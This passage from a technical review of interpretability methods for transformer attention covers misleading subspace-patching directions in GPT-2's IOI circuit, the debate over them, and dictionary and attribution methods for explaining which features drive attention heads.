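- A dormant direction could change the output, but its value barely varies on natural inputs.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant. Inputs with the feature give $(1, 0)$ and inputs without it give $(-1, 0)$. We take $(-1, 0)$ as the base and $(1, 0)$ as the source, and patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The components along $v$ are −0.71 and 0.71, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$:

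$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both inputs, and later layers respond to it. Patching the other way gives $(0, -1)$. The second coordinate thus changes with the source's feature, so the experiment looks like a success. Yet swapping either coordinate alone, or both together, would not change the output.

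Feed-forward layers are a likely place for a misleading direction. In GPT-2 small, each one expands the residual stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden values, and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ compresses them back to 768. At least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden values therefore have no effect on the layer's output. The hidden values also tend to retain information about whatever is in the residual stream, so the values along some of these directions vary with the feature. Because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, every direction in the residual stream has some pattern of hidden values that writes to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most feed-forward layers that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

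The same thing could happen in a head's keys. If the relevant queries are all $(0, 5)$, keys of $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ both score 0, so the feature doesn't affect the head's attention scores. After the patch above, the key is $(0, 1)$ and scores 5.

### A misleading direction in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The layer 8 feed-forward network lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers that read their position signal, but Wang and colleagues had not found that it contributed much.

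The researchers used DAS to train one direction in that layer's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on pairs of sentences with the same two names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each swap reduced the margin between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

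| What they swapped | Reduction in margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the hidden values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

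Swapping the hidden values along the trained direction removed almost half the margin, but replacing all the hidden values slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared after removing the component that the output matrix maps to zero. That component does nothing by itself, so its role in the swap must be to supply variation that activates the rest of the direction. The remaining component still had an effect of 13.5%, so it is only approximately dormant.

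As the theory predicts, the swap made the layer write a strong signal along the direction that the name movers use, where it normally writes little about the order of the names.

In another test, the researchers made a copy of the layer with random weights, trained a new direction in its hidden values, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the margin even more than the original direction did. The random copy had learned nothing about the task, so finding such a direction in a layer is poor evidence that the layer is involved in the task.

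The usual precautions would not have exposed the problem either. The direction still worked on test sentences with new names, objects and places, and a new template. Allowing 100 dimensions instead of one raised the reduction to 62% but did not remove the dependence on the unreadable part.

### A direction that passes the same tests

The direction in the residual stream has much better support. At least one later head can read any given direction there, so Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions read by the queries of three name mover heads as a stand-in for the readable part. The trained direction had 91% of its length in these dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction, and keeping only the trained direction's component in these dimensions preserved most of the effect.

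They also estimated the direction without DAS, by calculating which change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Swapping along the calculated direction reduced the margin by 111.5%. The inhibition heads write to the trained direction, so the researchers could identify the signal's source and the heads that use it.

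The location also helps, because by this point the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written at the last token. The signal from an earlier component can't bypass the swap, as it can when researchers patch a feed-forward layer. However, the trained direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, so training may have added something to the model's normal signal.

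### The link to rank-one fact editing

The same algebra explains a puzzle about editing facts in language models. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix $ab^T$ to a feed-forward layer's output matrix. For hidden values $x_b$, this changes the layer's output by $(b \cdot x_b)\,a$. Swapping along a direction $v$ from source values $x_s$ changes the output by

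$$\big(v \cdot (x_s - x_b)\big)\, W_{\text{out}}\, v$$

We can make the two changes equal by setting $a$ to this whole expression and choosing any $b$ with $b \cdot x_b = 1$. So for every successful swap along one direction, there is a rank-one edit that makes the same change at that token. The edit also affects all other tokens, but when Makelov and colleagues chose $b$ to keep those effects small, the model's predictions hardly differed from those after the swap.

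In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained directions for 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping values along these directions worked, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the readable part of each direction. Swapping the whole layer did almost nothing. The difference between the two subjects' hidden values had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the unreadable part and 0.4 with the readable part.

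The link also holds approximately in reverse. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. They scored each change by how far it moved the model towards certainty in the new fact, where 1 meant complete certainty. Without the unreadable part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it. A dormant pathway would explain this. Creating such a pathway is not a flaw in an edit, since an edit is meant to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the original fact.

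### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They expect a network to spread a feature over many directions, and nothing in training prevents some of these from being directions that the next weights ignore. A direction that tracks how the feature varies will therefore usually have a component that the next weights ignore. On this view, the swaps reveal the geometry of the network's representations, and a method that rejected every direction with such a component would reject good explanations.

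Their main example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had built. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The third value seems to carry the signal, but patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also works. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 5.

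Wu and colleagues tested the good direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, by removing its unreadable part. The readable part that remains is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change. The test therefore seems to reject the good direction.

That number depends on the vector's length, which is 0.45, whereas the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector to length 1 and say that this makes the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, and swapping along $(0, 0.89, 0.45)$ gives exactly 5. But the output weights read only a single direction, so the misleading direction has the same readable part after rescaling and also passes the test.

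Suppose instead that the next weights passed on the second and third values separately, and a later layer doubled one and added the other. The network would compute the same function, but the test would work, because the readable part of the misleading direction would be $(0, 1, 0)$, which never varies, while the good direction would keep its full effect. The test's result therefore depends on where researchers draw the boundary between components.

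Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If we rotate the toy network's hidden coordinates, the misleading direction can take the place of the good one. They answer that boundaries in a real model are less arbitrary, because attention heads and feed-forward layers tend to do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard a swap that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Measuring an effect by the reduction in margin can also exaggerate it. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same.

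This objection is weaker than it looks. In their own IOI experiments, a direction trained on any single head in layer 8 switched 0% of answers, even though heads 8.6 and 8.10 are known inhibition heads. A direction trained on the combined output of the layer's heads switched 48%. Evidently, a component can contribute to a shared signal without being able to switch the answer alone, as Makelov and colleagues had argued.

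The objection to the fact experiments is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also a coauthor of that version.

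The two sides still differ over whether a layer like the one in the IOI task plays no part or contains two subspaces whose effects cancel. In the two-dimensional example, $(-1, 0)$ is the sum of $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, whose second coordinates cancel. The swap reverses only the first vector, which breaks the cancellation. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely because it would have to occur in nearly every intervening layer, even one with random weights. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of cancellation as evidence of latent causal structure. Either way, the layer as a whole does not normally supply the signal, which is what matters for explaining how the name movers choose a token.

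### Unrestricted maps can match any algorithm

DAS only rotates activations before swapping coordinates. A more flexible method could bend and stretch them with another neural network, as long as it can reverse the transformation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, with no limit on this transformation, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it.

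The proof needs a few conditions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Every layer's activations identify the input uniquely.
- Some activation in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Because each input produces a different activation, a map can re-encode the activation as the value of the algorithm's variable on that input and a remainder that identifies everything else about the input. A swap then combines the source's value with the base's remainder. The map can assign this new combination to any activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a map works as a huge lookup table, so its success is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

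A smaller example shows how a map can perform a computation that the network performs only in later layers. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, $p$ and $q$, each 1 or −1, and later layers check whether they are equal. The map $(p, q) \to (pq, q)$ is reversible on these values, and its first coordinate is 1 exactly when the numbers match. Take $(1, 1)$ as the base and $(1, -1)$ as the source. Applying the map to both, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's, and reversing the map gives $(-1, 1)$, so the network outputs "unequal". The swap works for every pair of inputs, which makes the layer appear to store equality even though the map computes it.

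Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps on the IOI task, with a single variable for the order of the names. The maps reached interchange accuracies of nearly 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every step they tested. On the equality task that Geiger and colleagues had used for DAS, flexible maps scored over 80% on an untrained network.

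The maps were more limited in practice than in the theorem. The IOI map scored poorly on test sentences with names that were absent from training. On the equality task, the maps failed to match an algorithm that stores the first input unchanged, apparently because they were not flexible enough.

### What justifies linear maps

The proof doesn't apply to a linear map, because a linear map can't set the result for each combination of inputs separately. Once we fix the subspace, the patching formula determines the result of every swap. A single direction in a 768-dimensional space has 767 adjustable numbers, no matter how many sentences we use. In the example with $p$ and $q$, no single direction separates equal pairs from unequal ones, because the average component along any direction is zero for both groups.

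An attention head's queries, keys and values are linear in the residual stream apart from normalisation, which partly justifies using a linear subspace to describe what the head reads. A head that read the layer described above could put $p$, $q$ or a weighted sum of them into its query, but no direction in the query could represent whether they are equal unless an earlier layer had already computed that. This argument does not extend to everything a layer stores, because later feed-forward layers can combine values nonlinearly.

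The experiments support the same conclusion, though less firmly. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the IOI task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with its performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linearity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may learn part of the task too. And the misleading direction in the IOI experiments was linear, so restricting the maps to linear ones does not protect against dormant pathways.

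*One mechanism for many mental spaces* responds to the theorem with further tests. It trained a linear subspace on one kind of context, such as what a character believes, and used it to control others, such as what was true in the past. This beat a random baseline by a wide margin in three model families. A lookup table would be unlikely to transfer so widely, but transfer is weaker evidence against a dormant pathway, because the misleading IOI direction also worked on new sentences.

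### Finding where an alignment holds

An intermediate accuracy can also mean that a hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs for which it is right. They test swaps in both directions between pairs of inputs and link two inputs if both swaps work. They then search for a group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

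In the simplest example, a version of GPT-2 small was trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between tokens. DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. Among the inputs where swaps worked, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was C. Among the rest, "A and B" was nearly always true. The subspace therefore seemed to hold C rather than the final answer.

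The observed accuracy fits this explanation. Suppose a swap transfers only C, and A, B and C are independently true half the time. If the source's C is true, the answer is true, as predicted. If the source's C is false, the prediction is right only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.625 \approx 81\%$, close to the observed 78%.

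Li and colleagues then treated "A and B" as a separate variable, found a subspace for it, and repeated the process until they had recovered the structure of the formula. The way they choose a group partly guarantees high accuracy inside it, so the classifier's success on new inputs is important evidence. But the method relies on the same swaps as DAS. If a dormant pathway made the swap succeed on every pair, all the inputs would fall into one large group, with no sign of a problem.

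### Checks that separate the cases

The most direct check for a dormant pathway is to remove the part of the direction that later weights can't read. If $W$ contains those weights and $W^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the readable part is

$$v_{\text{read}} = \frac{W^{+} W v}{\lVert W^{+} W v \rVert}$$

For a direction in the residual stream that should affect a head's queries, $W$ is that head's $W_Q$. Dividing by the length avoids the problem in the toy network, where a short vector made a good direction look bad. The check is most useful when researchers already know which heads read the feature. If they include every later head, the weights together read the whole residual stream and the check removes nothing.

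Other checks detect different problems:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole component | Much less effect than the subspace alone | Dormant pathway, or parts that normally cancel |
| Compare natural inputs along the readable part | Little difference when the feature changes | Dormant pathway |
| Repeat the search with random weights | Equally good results | The search can create the effect |
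| Test on new names and templates | Accuracy falls sharply | Overfitting |
| Group inputs by which swaps work | Swaps fail mainly between groups | Missing variable in the hypothesis |

It also helps to search where all earlier contributions have been combined, such as in the residual stream, and to use a separate method to identify the heads that write and read the subspace. A search in a single head's queries or keys lacks the first advantage because the same signal can also pass through other heads, which the swap doesn't change. Researchers can still compare the head's natural scores with its scores after the swap. If the swap creates a difference in scores that the head never produces on ordinary text, it may be redirecting attention through a subspace that the head doesn't normally use to select a token.

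## Decomposing attention without naming the feature first

Researchers using matched inputs or trained swaps have to start with a hypothesis about the feature. The SVD of a QK matrix needs no hypothesis, but it uses only the weights and forces its directions to be orthogonal. Other methods learn components from a model's activations on ordinary text, and researchers interpret each one afterwards.

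### Expanding a score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced QK attribution, which splits an attention score among pairs of SAE features. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer. It describes a token's vector as a sum of feature directions $f_i$, a fixed bias $b$, and an error, which is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. With $p_i$ and $r_j$ for the strengths of the features, the attending token's vector $x$ and the attended token's vector $y$ are

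$$x = \sum_i p_i f_i + b + e_x, \qquad y = \sum_j r_j f_j + b + e_y$$

The score $x^T W_{QK}\, y$ is linear in each vector, so we can multiply out the sums:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j p_i r_j \, \big(f_i^T W_{QK} f_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. If the model normalises the vector before the head reads it, the method uses a linear approximation of that step. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and points out that the quantity in brackets depends only on the weights. The text determines the strengths, so two features with a large weight between them contribute nothing unless both are present.

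Suppose a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The table shows hypothetical contributions to a head's attention score from the second "Mary" to "Sue", with each feature's strength in brackets.

| Feature at "Mary" | "Comes after Mary" at "Sue" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 · 3 · 1 = 6 | 2 · 2 · 0 = 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 · 3 · 0 = 0 | 1 · 2 · 1.5 = 3 |

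The feature pairs contribute 9. If the bias terms add 1 and the head's actual score is 8, the error terms must be −2.

Kamath and colleagues found this pattern when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku such a text, which it completes with "Sue". "Mary" interacted with "comes after Mary", the two aunt-or-uncle features interacted with each other, and the cross terms were weak. A single pair of directions can't produce this pattern, because each entry in the table would be a number for its row times a number for its column, so two non-zero entries on the diagonal would make the other two non-zero as well. The matrix of contributions therefore has rank at least 2. There were also several other interactions, including a general tendency to attend to names.

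*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns such terms into rules that raise or lower the likelihood of an output feature when one feature occurs earlier in the text and another occurs at the current position.

### Tests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attention score affects the answer only if the head then copies something useful. To find the relevant heads, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one token and a feature at another token in the next layer. This contribution depends on the strengths of the two features, the head's OV matrix and its attention weight. They use SAEs at every layer because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. However, this makes their attributions through feed-forward layers nonlinear, so the attributions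 may hold only for the prompt being studied.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, where the earlier trace could not explain why the model attended to "Sally", the important heads searched both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from only the keys of these heads, which were roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, removing the features from fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the removal.

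They also traced how "Sally" got the information that "Aunt" came before it. In the standard induction circuit, a previous-token head does this by position alone. Here, the heads matched a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". But the analysis left out position, so it doesn't show how much the heads relied on content.

In another case, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads responsible for its answer attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The query-side bias contributed to this attention on its own, and features indicating an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthened the attention. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it at A or C, and report that the model's responses supported this explanation. They could not fully trace how the model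 recognised 1945 as correct, because the relevant inputs were in the SAE's reconstruction error.

A third case involved heads that check whether a statement is true. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In one group of heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. A second group did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The weights also distinguish the two groups without an SAE, since the eigenvalues of the QK matrices tend to be positive in the first group and negative in the second.

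These interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of feature pairs because they test whether the listed features control the head, but they cover only a few prompts in one model. The statement-checking heads seemed to play similar roles for sums such as 18+5=23, but the researchers generally expect heads to play other roles on a broader range of text.

Explanations would be simpler if the model itself used attention more sparingly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of a typical link between features then required 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

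### Why the winning token's score is not enough

QK attribution explains the score of one token, but the softmax compares that score with all the others. In this invented example, a name mover has to choose between two names:

| Token | Both are names | Already repeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| John | 5 | −4 | 1 |

The head gives "Mary" 98% of its attention. The list of terms for "Mary" contains only the match between names, which is equally strong for "John". "Mary" gets more attention because "John" also has a negative term. Without that term, each name would get half the attention.

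Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms at every token, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Subtracting John's terms from Mary's would work here, leaving only the 4 points from repetition. In a long text, there is one such comparison for every rival token.

Because tokens compete for a head's attention, a head could follow a rule such as "attend to a name if there is one, and otherwise to the first token" by scoring names higher than the first token. Analyzing one pair of tokens at a time would miss this rule.

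### Training dictionaries on the attention pattern

An SAE on the residual stream is trained to reconstruct everything in a token's vector, including information that a given head doesn't use. It may also use many of its features to represent differences between low attention scores, which barely affect the attention weights.

In 2024, Wynroe and Sharkey instead trained two dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns. Lee and colleagues describe this work as learning a sparse mask in QK space. One dictionary turns the residual stream into queries and the other turns it into keys. The main training loss compares the resulting attention weights with the model's own, so errors in tokens the head ignores add little to it. An additional loss keeps the queries and keys close to the originals. Without it, training could rotate both in the same way and leave every attention score unchanged.

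The next step is to learn which features interact. If $M_{ij}$ is the dot product of query feature $i$ and key feature $j$ in a given head, the score becomes

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j p_i \,\big(m_{ij} M_{ij}\big)\, r_j$$

The mask values $m_{ij}$ start at 1, and training pushes as many as possible to zero while preserving the attention pattern. Unlike reading $M$ directly, this accounts for pairs of features that have a large dot product but rarely occur together, or whose contribution disappears in the softmax.

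In three layers of GPT-2 small, each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. The mask removed over 99.9% of about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. That percentage overstates the sparsity, because 80% to 95% of the features never became active and removing their pairs had no effect. The mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs among features that did become active.

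The method found name features in name mover 10.0 without any labels. It found separate query features that led to the same "name" key feature, so a head may attend to names for more than one reason. Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret. The method doesn't explain what a head copies, since it models only queries and keys.

### Splitting the whole space by distance

SAE features are single directions, and an SAE does not indicate which ones belong together. "The previous token is John" and "the previous token is Mary" are separate features, although both are values of the same variable. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for the subspace that holds the whole variable.

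Many features exclude each other. A token has only one predecessor, for example, so a model can store all the possible predecessors in overlapping directions without much interference. But it needs to keep those directions separate from the ones for features that can occur at the same time, such as position. Ideally, each group of mutually exclusive features would have its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

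Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the space with a matrix $R$ and divides the rotated coordinates into groups. It then adjusts $R$ so that each activation lies close to another activation within every group:

$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert (R h_n)^{(s)} - (R h_{n^*})^{(s)} \big\rVert, \qquad R^T R = I$$

Here $(R h_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $h_n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that subspace.

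To see why short distances help, suppose a model stores two independent yes-or-no variables along the axes of a plane, and we have one activation for each combination, $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If we split the plane along its axes, every point shares each of its coordinates with another point, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are zero. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees first, one coordinate takes the values 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The outer points are now 1.41 from their nearest neighbours, and the average distance is 0.71, as it is for the other coordinate. Minimising the average distance therefore recovers the original axes.

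The rotation can't determine how many dimensions each variable needs. The method therefore starts with small subspaces of equal size, 32 dimensions each in GPT-2 small, and regularly estimates how much information each pair of subspaces shares. If two subspaces share too much information for their size, the method merges them and continues training.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on a toy network with 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. The network learned to store the groups in orthogonal subspaces of its 12-dimensional space. Using only the activations, the method recovered two six-dimensional subspaces that each depended almost entirely on one group. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close but imperfect because the rotation sometimes got stuck.

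These toy features fit the method's assumptions. When each group was active only a quarter of the time, features from different groups rarely occurred together, and their representations in the network itself were no longer fully orthogonal.

### Known variables in GPT-2 small

For a test on a real model, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier studies had traced in GPT-2 small:

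- the previous token
- the position of the repeated name in the IOI task, at two points in the circuit
- the identity of that name
- the starting year in a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"

They swapped one subspace at a time and measured whether the effect was concentrated in a single subspace. Their score, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if only one has any. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, so that a method could not do well by putting everything into one large subspace.

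The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for directions of greatest variation and 0.21 for random directions. For the previous token, the largest effect was 3.60 logits and the next largest was 0.03. The effect was more spread out for the identity of the repeated name. These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of 24 settings, whose average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. They also chose the best version of the SAE clusters.

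To interpret a subspace, they collected tokens whose activations pointed in nearly the same direction within it and looked for what the texts had in common. After layer 4, they found 11 subspaces. One held the previous token, one the position, one the topic, and one whether the current token was a repeat. Five more held slightly different information about the last few tokens. They could not interpret the other two.

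One subspace after layer 8 was also hard to interpret, because almost all its activations pointed in the same direction. Yet swapping it had by far the largest effect on the repeated name's position in the IOI task.

Huang and Hahn argue that their method is unlikely to produce the misleading directions described in the previous section. Such a direction mixes a part that carries a feature with a dormant part. The perpendicular direction then carries the same feature, so the two subspaces share a lot of information, which the method is designed to avoid. They also made their swaps in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the swap. Misleading results should therefore be less common, but they are still possible because the method only reduces shared information and relies on imperfect estimates of it.

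### Context and stored knowledge

In larger models, Huang and Hahn looked for separate subspaces for answering a question from the context and from stored knowledge. One prompt contains the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about which prize he won. The model can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from its stored knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied from the context about 60% of the time.

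The replacement activations came from two altered prompts. In one, an invented name replaced both mentions of Planck, so the model had no stored knowledge to use but could still copy from the context. In the other, the invented name replaced only the first mention, which broke the link to the context. Swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from the first altered prompt made Qwen choose the context answer every time. Swapping in the same subspace from the second left the rate of stored-knowledge answers unchanged. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of context. Gemma 2 2B also had subspaces that mattered mainly for one kind of answer, while subspaces produced by ordinary ways of dividing the space usually affected both.

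Huang and Hahn point out that the subspaces could hold something that helps the model retrieve the knowledge, such as the person's identity or the fact that a name has appeared before, rather than the knowledge itself. They also selected the layers and settings that worked best.

The method divides the residual stream rather than a head's queries and keys. Huang and Hahn suggest using a head's weights to find which subspaces it reads from and writes to. This would give a circuit that applies to any input, but they have not yet built one.

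### Testing dictionaries on the IOI task

On the IOI task, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with a dictionary they built from labels. For each IOI sentence, they recorded the correct name, the repeated name and which came first. The dictionary's feature for the correct name "Mary" is the average activation for sentences with that answer, minus the average for all sentences. They used three tests:

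- Sufficiency: they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the margin between the names survived.
- Necessity: they replaced the activations with their average plus the reconstruction's error. If the error still contains useful information, the margin falls less than it does when only the average remains.
- Control: they changed one attribute by exchanging features, then checked whether the model made the same prediction as it would with activations from a sentence that really had the new attribute.

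The control test also needs to measure how much of the activation the edit replaces. A dictionary could have one feature for every combination of names and order. Swapping one such feature for another could change any attribute, but only by overwriting all of them.

Standard SAEs trained on IOI sentences passed the sufficiency and necessity tests, but those trained on general web text did not. In the control test, standard SAEs did much worse than the labelled dictionary. Two newer designs came close to the labelled dictionary when trained on IOI sentences, especially when the researchers chose features by their fit to the desired change rather than by their interpretation. One of these designs had an advantage because it was set to use three features per activation, the same number as the labelled dictionary.

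An SAE can also miss a feature that a head uses. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the margin by about 0.5 logits. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs found reasonable features for up to 85% of the correct names but at most 10% of the repeated names. The correct name had a slightly larger effect on the activation, and when Makelov and colleagues reduced that effect, the SAEs found more features for repeated names. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning.

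With the labelled dictionary, the researchers split this head's attention scores into feature pairs, most of which contributed almost nothing. Matching the repeated name in the query with the same name in the key lowered that token's score, as expected. A match on the correct name also lowered its score, so the head had to distinguish the two names by position. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 had already copied the correct name to the last token, where head 10.0 reads it; they did not suppress that name.

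SAEs can still suggest features that people have overlooked. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) applied SAEs to attention outputs and found that GPT-2's position signal in the IOI task tracks whether a name comes before or after "and".

The text that activates a feature may be a poor guide to what changing the feature does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four pairs of model and sparse autoencoder. When removing a feature changed the output, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the change right 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions from linear probes, which measure how features vary with behaviour, were right 17% to 35% of the time, worse than guessing.

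### The same heads on ordinary text

A task such as IOI shows only part of what a head does. In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues presented a tool that shows how a head behaves across a broad range of text and combines this view with QK attribution. They used it on four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One was an induction head that matched rhymes. It attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because a feature for the vowel sound in the query matched a feature for the same sound in the key. It copied what an ordinary induction head copies. The usual score for finding induction heads is based on repeated tokens, so it would not capture this behaviour.

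Another was an early head known from the line-breaking study, where it helps measure line width. On ordinary text, it also attended between the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and between the parts of long words. The queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours formed separate clusters along their main directions of variation. These clusters are a useful clue, but the main directions of variation may have no effect on attention. Feature pairs from individual examples suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but a test of every year showed that it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

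The head that selects multiple-choice answers, by contrast, had no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples on ordinary text. It seemed to match content the model had marked as relevant with a query for that kind of content, in both dialogues and sentiment tasks. Features for different kinds of relevance were almost orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights brought them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head may have a single function that needs many dimensions, but they have no description of that function precise enough to test.

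The last head attended to the city that didn't belong in a list. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% by chance. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights were applied, that similarity was −0.47, while the similarity between countries and cities elsewhere was about 0.01. The head therefore suppresses attention from a country to its own cities.

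This rule was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at the "a", so the word itself did not reveal why the head attended to it. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries also reduced the attention, to a median of 0.27, so most of the drop seems to have another cause. The researchers regard the rule as only part of what the head does.

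### Supervision, dimensions and error

| Method | What people must supply | Variables with several dimensions | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Labels for features after training | Spread over many feature pairs | Error terms in each score |
| Dictionaries trained on attention | Labels for features after training | Spread over many feature pairs | Differences from the true attention pattern |
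| Neighbour distance minimisation | Interpretations of subspaces after training | Kept together if the split is right | Subspaces that nobody can interpret |
| Contrastive covariance | A named feature and matched inputs | Found as one subspace | The rest of the attention score |

Labelling features after training is still supervision, and a wrong label can be as misleading as a badly chosen contrast. Contrastive covariance also requires no training, and Lee and colleagues could estimate how much of a score their binding subspaces explained.

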